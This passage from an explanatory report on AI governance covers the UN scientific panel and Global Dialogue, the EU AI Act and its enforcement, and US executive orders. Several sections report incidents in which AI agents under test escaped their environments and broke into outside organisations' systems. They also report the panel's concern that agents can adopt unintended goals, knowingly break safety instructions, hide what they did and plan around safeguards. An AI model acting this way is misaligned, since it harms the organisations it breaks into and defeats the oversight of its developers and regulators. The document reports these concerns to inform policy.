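One of the panel's two co-chairs must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first two are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Bengio's double role may help the two projects avoid duplicating work, but it also makes agreement between their reports weaker evidence than it would be if different people had led them.

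### Safeguards that can't keep pace

The panel published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's evidence. The panel found that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. At that rate, the tasks grow to between three and eight times their size between annual reports. The panel also documented links between severe mental-health harms and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.

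AI capabilities are easier to measure than safeguards. Researchers can time how long a task takes a person and check whether an agent completes it, but they have no similar scale for how well a safeguard would hold up against a more capable model. The conclusion that safeguards are falling behind capabilities is therefore partly a judgement, though a plausible one. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel and the International AI Safety Report both found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release.

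The panel also described a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence to govern AI, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Even so, the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. A government that accepts the warning about safeguards still has to decide whether to require outside tests, make developers liable for harm or restrict the training of new models.

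A brief in September was more pointed. It followed an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, Bengio explained that losing control of an AI requires a goal its developers didn't intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. All three had now occurred together in a real system.

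The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, better passwords and firewalls won't be enough, because an agent that understands a safeguard may be able to plan around it. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to take the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

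The panel had planned for its early briefs to cover the environment, child safety and how well different governance tools work. It was able to switch to a current incident and publish within a few months because it didn't need governments to agree on the subject or the wording.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The post links to the UN's FAQ for these figures, but the FAQ now lists over 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations. On either count, more than four-fifths of the UN's members took part. Six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers attended.

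Before the meeting, governments, organisations and individuals sent in 1,532 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. The disagreement therefore divided governments from companies, researchers and campaigners, as well as rich countries from poor ones, which is how people often describe it. People with strong views were more likely to write in, so the submissions can't be treated as an opinion poll.

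The US government had called the Dialogue an overreach in February but still sent Katie Strickland, an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

António Guterres made most of the concrete proposals. He announced a pledge on child safety and a network for sharing capacity-building support, pressed for a global fund for AI, and urged that every AI data centre run on renewable energy by 2030. He also called for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject the resolution excludes from the Dialogue. None of this obliged any government to act, because the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum.

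### Human rights and access in the national statements

An EJIL: Talk! analysis of the statements that governments submitted found a clear split over the need for a global approach based on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted human-centred AI "grounded in international human rights law". The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did the statements of Türkiye, Japan and a group of states that promotes cooperation on AI capacity-building.

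The split is real, but it may be less deep than the statements suggest. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, so its silence on human rights in Geneva can hardly mean that it rejects them. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 and had spoken for it in the General Assembly that February, but its own statement invoked human rights law. Joint statements for so many countries tend to leave out what divides them. The Group had also accepted resolution 79/325, which lists human rights among the Dialogue's seven themes, so their omission from its statement is better evidence of its priorities than of opposition to them.

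Still, priorities matter in a two-day meeting. Suppose a health ministry wants to buy an AI system that reads chest scans. A government that puts access first will ask whether its hospitals can afford the system and have the computers and staff to run it. One that puts human rights first will ask whether the system works equally well for all patients and how someone can challenge a wrong result. The ministry needs answers to both sets of questions, but a fund for equipment would help only with the first.

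The most widespread theme in governments' statements was access to AI, together with the ability to set conditions on its use. The EJIL: Talk! analysis argues that this theme could produce commitments because it fits the UN's existing work on development. It found that governments said much less about security. Many wanted some coordination of rules, but they said little about which forum should stop AI development from becoming a threat to peace.

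### What the co-chairs recorded

The first Dialogue's co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. They published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four "areas of emerging convergence" that they identified. These correspond roughly to the four themes of the meeting:

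| Theme in Geneva | Common ground, according to the co-chairs |
|---|---|
| Opportunities and effects of AI | AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access |
| AI divides | Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect who can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI; compatible rules | No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together |
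| Human rights and human oversight | Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life |

The distinction between access and capacity is the most useful idea here. A country that rents a foreign chatbot has access to AI, but it also needs data, computers and trained people to adapt a model to its own languages or check whether the model is safe.

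The match in the third row is the weakest. The theme's title included safety, but the corresponding area of agreement is about cooperation in general. None of the four areas mentions testing, dangerous capabilities or loss of human control, although the panel had presented its warning about safeguards at the same meeting. The co-chairs may have been trying to reflect what most delegations talked about, and governments had ranked capacity-building first. The omission therefore doesn't prove that governments oppose safety measures, but the next co-chairs will have little agreement on safety to build on.

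The four areas also contain no prohibitions. Civil-society groups had asked the co-chairs to include some "red lines", according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. These were bans on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. The ban on lethal force would have conflicted with the exclusion of military AI. But the ban on social scoring went little further than what UNESCO's members had already accepted in 2021, and the ban on surveillance was probably narrower than what they had accepted.

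The co-chairs recorded more agreement on human rights than the national statements might suggest. They could do this because the summary is their own account and no government had to approve it, but this also means a government that dislikes the passage can say it never agreed to it. The wording is also mild, since a ministry could "consider" human rights and still buy the system.

According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs acknowledged that governments still disagree about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. Governments have yet to agree on what to govern, what to do first and which body should do it.

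### What New York is supposed to produce

Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They have a harder job than their predecessors because the resolution requires them to consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These understandings will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact due in September 2027.

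The resolution doesn't define a common understanding. It could be just a list of subjects, such as child safety and the reporting of serious incidents, or it could include what governments should do about them. A list would be much easier to agree on but would add little to the four areas from Geneva. The best sign of progress would be an understanding on a specific question, such as which facts a government should share when an AI agent developed on its territory breaks into a computer system abroad.

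The outcome also matters for whether the Dialogue continues. The resolution provides for annual meetings, alternating between Geneva and New York, but leaves the Assembly to decide at the review whether to keep the panel and the Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a July meeting thought the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more session. The panel members' terms run until February 2029.

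### Legitimacy and the lowest common denominator

Supporters of the UN's work on AI argue that everyone should be able to help govern the technology because it affects everyone, and that only the UN includes every country. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* describes this inclusiveness as the main value many of the Dialogue's founders see in it. At the AI summits, the host decides whom to invite, and at the G7, seven governments and the EU write the text. Governments that had no say in those texts have a reason to prefer the UN.

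Countries with a seat may still struggle to take part. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) points out that meetings in Geneva and New York mean travel costs and visa problems for some participants from the Global South. The resolution asks the UN to support both bodies from existing resources and encourages donors to help with travel. For Geneva, the UN names four donors: two German political foundations, a Southeast Asian foundation and Slovakia's foreign ministry. That is little support for a process meant to include the whole world. The months of consultations before New York may be harder for small delegations than the two-day meeting.

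Critics often say that universal bodies can agree only on what the most reluctant government will accept. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the inclusion that makes the UN process legitimate also makes agreement on substance harder.

The Geneva meeting produced vague results, but vetoes don't explain why, because governments did not have to agree to the results. The co-chairs were probably being cautious because they wanted every government to come back. The New York meeting will be a better test of whether requiring agreement leads to vagueness, since governments will have to agree on the wording.

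Universal membership didn't force UNESCO's members to make their recommendation vague. They accepted a specific limit on surveillance and social scoring, even though some of them were using AI for surveillance at the time. They could agree to it because there was no penalty for breaking it, and the precise wording did little to restrain them. The G7's code isn't enforceable either, though only a handful of governments negotiated it.

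The General Assembly doesn't always need unanimity. In February 2026 the United States objected to the panel and lost the vote 117 to two. A large majority can create a body, appoint its members and publish its findings over American objections, but it can't make the United States cooperate. This matters because most of the leading AI companies are American.

PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) argues that the UN should pay more attention to how frontier AI is produced, but concedes that neither the United States nor China seems eager to open its laboratories to an international body. It cites the history of nuclear inspections as grounds for some hope. An agreement between Washington and Moscow looked impossible in 1953, but four years later the International Atomic Energy Agency was at work, because both had concluded that they were better off seeing into each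 other's programmes. The example supports the idea of inspections, but on this account they became possible because the two rivals changed their minds, rather than because of the UN's wide membership.

The panel is the UN's best answer to the charge so far. Governments from every region chose its members, which gives its findings a claim to legitimacy that those of a company or a single country would lack. But the members can publish findings without those governments' consent, so they were able to warn about safeguards in July and about a named company's agents in September. It's too early to tell whether governments that distrust Western institutes will trust the panel more, or whether any will change a law because of it.

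The experts Tanner and colleagues describe expected the General Assembly to achieve little of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving models with public weights. One of them thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. Governments that support the UN process don't rely on it alone. China, for example, voted for the panel but also persuaded 28 other countries to help it found a separate organisation for AI cooperation.

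## The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can order a company to change how it develops AI, a power no UN body has. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere mostly responded to AI with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. The rules apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU as well as to European ones.

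The Act has two sets of rules. The first covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and sets duties that depend on what people use the product for. The second covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. Bertuzzi (2026) explains in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that lawmakers added the rules for models later because the 2021 proposal dealt only with applications of AI.

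### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, describes four levels of risk for AI systems:

| Level | Examples | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; reading employees' emotions; building face databases by scraping the internet | Nobody may sell or use them in the EU, with narrow exceptions |
| High | Sorting CVs, scoring loan applicants, marking exams, assisting in surgery | Checks before sale and monitoring afterwards |
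| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or that AI made the content |
| Minimal | Spam filters | Almost nothing new |

The risk level under the Act depends on the use, so the same technology can fall under several levels. A language model that sorts a shop's emails poses minimal risk, but it becomes part of a high-risk system if the shop uses it to choose staff.

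The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. UNESCO's recommendation also rejects social scoring but attaches no penalties.

### A recruitment tool under the Act

The EU AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use because a bad system can shut people out of work. If a supermarket chain buys a CV-ranking tool from a software company and uses it to decide whom to interview, the Act calls the software company the provider and the supermarket chain the deployer, and gives each its own duties.

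The provider has to do most of the work, and most of it comes before the first sale:

1. It looks for ways the tool could harm people and reduces those risks. If past managers mostly hired men, for instance, a tool trained on their decisions might rank women lower.
2. It trains and tests the tool on relevant, representative data and checks for bias. The Act lets it use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this, under strict conditions.
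3. It makes sure that the tool is accurate and secure, that it records what it does, and that a person can overrule it.
4. It writes technical documentation for regulators and instructions for customers, including the tool's accuracy and known limits.
5. It checks the tool against all these requirements, signs a declaration that the tool meets them, adds the EU's CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

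The supermarket chain has to follow the instructions, put a trained person in charge of oversight, keep the tool's records for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using AI to assess them. A rejected applicant can ask the chain to explain what part the tool played in the decision. If the tool turns out to have discriminated illegally, the provider has to report this to the national authority, which can make the provider fix or withdraw the tool.

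The provider of a recruitment tool carries out the final check itself, without an independent inspector. AI companies also judge their own safeguards under the Seoul commitments. But under the Act, a regulator can demand the documentation and fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, so an inadequate check is much riskier for the company.

A provider can argue that its tool does something too minor to count as high-risk, such as converting CVs to a common format. The provider must then record its reasons and register the tool. This exception is unlikely to cover a tool that ranks applicants, because the Act doesn't allow it for systems that profile people.

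None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer.

### Duties for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers have to document their models, adopt a policy on EU copyright law, publish a summary of their training data, and give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can do. If the recruitment tool runs on one of OpenAI's models, the tool's maker needs that information to meet its own duties. Providers of open-source models can skip the documentation under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk.

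The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, even if its training took 10^24 operations. The guidelines explain how the Commission reads the law, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means.

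Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks linked to chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep those models secure.

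### Working out the 10^25 threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers usually estimate the total with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

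6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

or 3.6 times the threshold. With the same training data, a model would stay under the threshold if it had fewer than about 111 billion parameters.

The formula gives the same result as one of the Commission's own examples. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, for which the Commission gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

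It works less well for some newer designs. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion at a time would need about 2.9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is less than a third of the threshold. But the European Commission's *Recital 111* includes the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. The formula leaves this out if a developer counts only the tokens from the first stage of training, so a model that appears to be just under the threshold may be above it.

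The amount of computation is also an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is, as the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines. In 2024, training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), and only a handful of companies had done it. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross the threshold with models far from the frontier. Better training methods will also let some developers build dangerous models below it.

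The Act allows for the threshold being wrong in either direction. A developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which is much quicker than amending the law. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 version of the text. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate before training ends whether a model will reach it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that developers have to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model reaches the threshold or they expect it to.

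### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to test their models and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides some of this detail. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote it in about ten months, and the Commission endorsed it in August 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

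Developers that sign the safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks they would not accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. They also accept deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, whereas the G7's code sets no deadline.

The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign at all, and no Chinese developer was on the list in August 2025. A year later, Bertuzzi still described Meta as the notable exception among leading Western developers. (More than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which is easy to confuse with this one.)

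Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can show that it complies by following the code or by other adequate means. Meta therefore has to demonstrate to the AI Office that its own measures are adequate, while a signatory can rely on a code that the Commission has already accepted. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

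A harmonised standard would give companies more protection. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes a reference to each one in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators must treat it as complying with the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

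The code doesn't give this presumption. If the AI Office doubts a signatory's tests, the signatory can use the code as evidence but still has to show that it met its duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes the codes as having "limited legal effect". A code's advantage is that it can be written quickly. The experts finished theirs before the duties for models began, while the standards for high-risk systems were so late that the EU had to change the law.

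### The timetable and the 2026 amendment

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The EU published it on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. Its duties begin in stages, some of which the 2026 amendment moved:

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
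| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI for making sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| Supervision of models released before August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
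| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Sources disagree on when the EU adopted the amendment. According to the Official Journal, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, made its decision on 29 June. Both signed the text on 8 July, the date in its title. This is probably why *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives that day as the date of adoption. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have started.

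The EU delayed the rules because companies didn't have the standards they needed. For example, the Act requires a recruitment tool to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but doesn't give a number or a method for measuring it. A standard could supply the method. Without one, each provider would have to guess what a regulator would accept, and might have to rebuild its product if it guessed wrong. The amendment also cites member states' delays in setting up the authorities that are supposed to supervise the rules.

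The Commission wanted the new start date to depend on when standards and other support were ready. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Fixed dates make planning easier and don't reward anyone for holding up a standard. But if the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in December 2027.

The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, so the process took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. A binding law can therefore change fairly quickly, though this case was unusually easy because the old deadline was close and most of the changes reduced what companies had to do. The new ban on sexual deepfakes shows that lawmakers can also add a restriction quickly when few people will defend the practice. Stricter duties on frontier developers would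 probably take longer.

### Did the amendment only buy time?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much, especially in its requirements for high-risk systems. On this view, companies that can't afford to comply in 2026 will face much the same costs in 2027.

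According to AKOS, the Commission presented its proposals as a way to reduce paperwork and make the EU more competitive. The Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), describes the delay more narrowly, as a way to prevent legal uncertainty while keeping the law's main provisions.

These positions are compatible to some extent. If the main problem is missing standards, more time is the right remedy, provided that the standards arrive. If the duties are too heavy, a delay won't solve the problem. The delay doesn't show which diagnosis is right, because nobody has yet had to comply with the high-risk duties. Companies' costs in the first year after December 2027 will be much better evidence.

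The amendment did more than delay the rules. It added the ban, moved AI in machinery to a separate law, and extended some concessions for small firms to medium-sized ones. It also weakened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so employers now only have to take measures to support this. But the core requirements for the recruitment tool are much the same as before.

The delay also means that job applicants, whom the Act is meant to protect, must wait another 16 months for the new safeguards, and some will wait longer. A provider that lawfully sells its tool before the new start date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. A company could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years. Software changes often, so many products will probably lose this exemption fairly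 soon, but providers now have a reason to avoid major redesigns.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It also supervises most systems that, like ChatGPT, were built by the same company as their underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office has been able to use its full powers over models since 2 August 2026. However, models released before August 2025 don't come under its supervision until August 2027, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025).

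The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to the source code and weights of a model it has decided to evaluate, and to the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, so the company can't see which weaknesses they are looking for.

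If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings. It must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and it can impose a fine up to five years after the breach. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious harm, it can temporarily keep a model off the EU market without waiting for proceedings.

The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. According to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web, a company can also be fined just for refusing an information request or giving misleading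 answers.

These powers matter because voluntary access can be slow. The EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web.

The AI Office may not have enough people to use its powers well. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). They have to supervise companies that can pay the same experts far more. The 2026 amendment calls for the Commission to provide enough permanent technical staff, and the office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists and on specialist safety firms.

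The staff is small and has to choose its cases. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission should also look at risks to fundamental rights rather than spend all its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control. But the first inquiries are about AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

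In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The UN panel examined this incident in September. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. The Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters).

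Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but didn't name the providers. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

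On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, and Reuters repeated, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So far, the Commission has used the Act to make two leading developers answer questions about their containment methods, but it hasn't found a breach or fined either company over the incidents.

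### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The main legal obstacle is that the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of AI models before they reach the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover either incident because both happened during tests.

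The people who spoke to Bloomberg offered a different reading, in which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give this argument some support, because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and under the Act, developers are expected to manage systemic risks throughout that life. But guidelines can't override an exemption in the law, and a company that disagreed could take the question to the Court of Justice.

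Two details could decide whether the exemption applies. A model would be much harder to describe as a prototype if the company had already released it before the incident. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is certainly acting in the real world, but this rule seems to be meant for planned trials, and neither company intended to test its model on the victims.

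The answer will affect much more than these two cases. If the lawyers are right, a developer could train a model that is very good at hacking, test it carelessly for months and have no duties under the Act until it decided to sell it. Other laws, such as those against hacking, might still apply, but they mostly deal with harm after it happens. The Council of Europe's treaty leaves a similar gap. If the Commission is right, developers will have to meet EU expectations on containment before release, even in laboratories in California.

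That would be a strong claim to authority over research abroad. EU lawmakers also had an understandable reason to exempt research in 2024. They didn't want universities and start-ups to face product rules before they had a product. The exemption makes sense for a model that can do no harm until someone sells it, but much less sense for agents that can act on the internet during a test.

### Companies outside the EU

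The Act applies to providers that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It can also apply when a company uses an AI system outside the EU to produce results for use in the EU, for instance when an Indian firm ranks CVs for a bank in Paris. Model providers based outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative in the EU to deal with the AI Office.

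In the payoff table, a country that chose strict rules alone did worse than a rival with lax ones. The Act avoids part of this problem because its rules depend on where a company sells, not where it is based. OpenAI has to meet the same duties in the EU as France's Mistral, so Mistral doesn't lose customers at home to a less regulated competitor. Because most frontier developers are American or Chinese, foreign companies bear much of the cost of complying with the rules on systemic risk. This makes the rules easier for EU governments to accept but gives other governments a reason to resist them.

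The EU's power over AI companies depends on how much they want to sell there. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to reach Europe a few weeks later than other markets, which is a minor drawback. A company that found the duties too expensive could stay out of the EU market altogether. The Act is harder to enforce against a foreign developer that publishes its model weights online and has no staff or income in the EU. The Commission could fine the developer but might struggle to collect the money, and nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

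The US could also retaliate against enforcement. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American business. There is no public evidence that the risk of retaliation has held back the AI Office. But the Commission would have to consider trade as well as AI in deciding whether to fine OpenAI or Anthropic, and it may well prefer to settle for promises of better containment.

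### What say did outsiders have?

Governments outside the EU had no vote on the Act. The Commission proposed it, and the European Parliament and the governments of the 27 member states amended and adopted it. Foreign governments could lobby, and people and companies anywhere could answer the Commission's public consultations, but EU lawmakers had no duty to respond to them. A British or Kenyan company that sells in the EU must therefore follow rules that its own government had no formal part in making.

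Large companies could make themselves heard more easily than most governments, because they could afford staff in Brussels and the Commission needed their technical knowledge. OpenAI told Bertuzzi that it had worked closely with the Commission on implementing the Act, including on the codes of practice. Outside experts also had more influence on the Code of Practice than on the Act itself, since the Commission chose people such as Bengio, a Canadian, to lead the drafting. The EU could therefore draw on expertise from abroad, although people outside the EU still had no vote.

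People outside the EU also get less from the Act. If the provider of the recruitment tool sells it to a supermarket chain in Nairobi, a rejected applicant there can't use the Act to demand an explanation. The applicant may still benefit if the provider chooses to sell the same improved version everywhere, which is cheaper than maintaining two. The Act's bans apply to sale and use in the EU, not to exports.

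## The United States and China

Most developers subject to the AI Act's rules on systemic risk are based in the United States or China. These two governments can regulate frontier models before developers sell them abroad, and an agreement between the two would cover most of the companies that build such models.

### The June order on early access

The Trump administration came in promising to keep government out of the AI industry's way, and it rescinded requirements from the Biden years, as Axios' *AI+ Government* recounts. Its approach changed once models became good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which provides for the following steps:

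1. Officials run classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and decide what level of ability makes one a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. A software company, for example, could use the time to fix flaws in its own products.

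Law firms describe the 30 days differently. King & Spalding puts them immediately before public release, whereas Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* puts them immediately before release to the trusted partners. On the second reading, the public could wait much longer than a month, because the partners' period of access would come between the 30 days and public release.

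Every step is optional for the developer. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which nothing in that part of the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Officials had until 1 August to work out the details.

### Licensing in practice?

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. To block only foreigners, Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality, which probably explains why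 it withdrew the models for everyone. The models became available again on 1 July.

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration and didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in the national-security publication Lawfare, argues that all this amounts to a licensing system in practice. Two think tanks with quite different politics agree. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the June events as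 confirming a prediction its author made when Trump signed the order.

The text of the order clearly supports the administration. Just Security, a law and policy site, adds that the order could not lawfully have created a permit system because it relies on no statute that would allow one, and courts would quickly have stopped any attempt.

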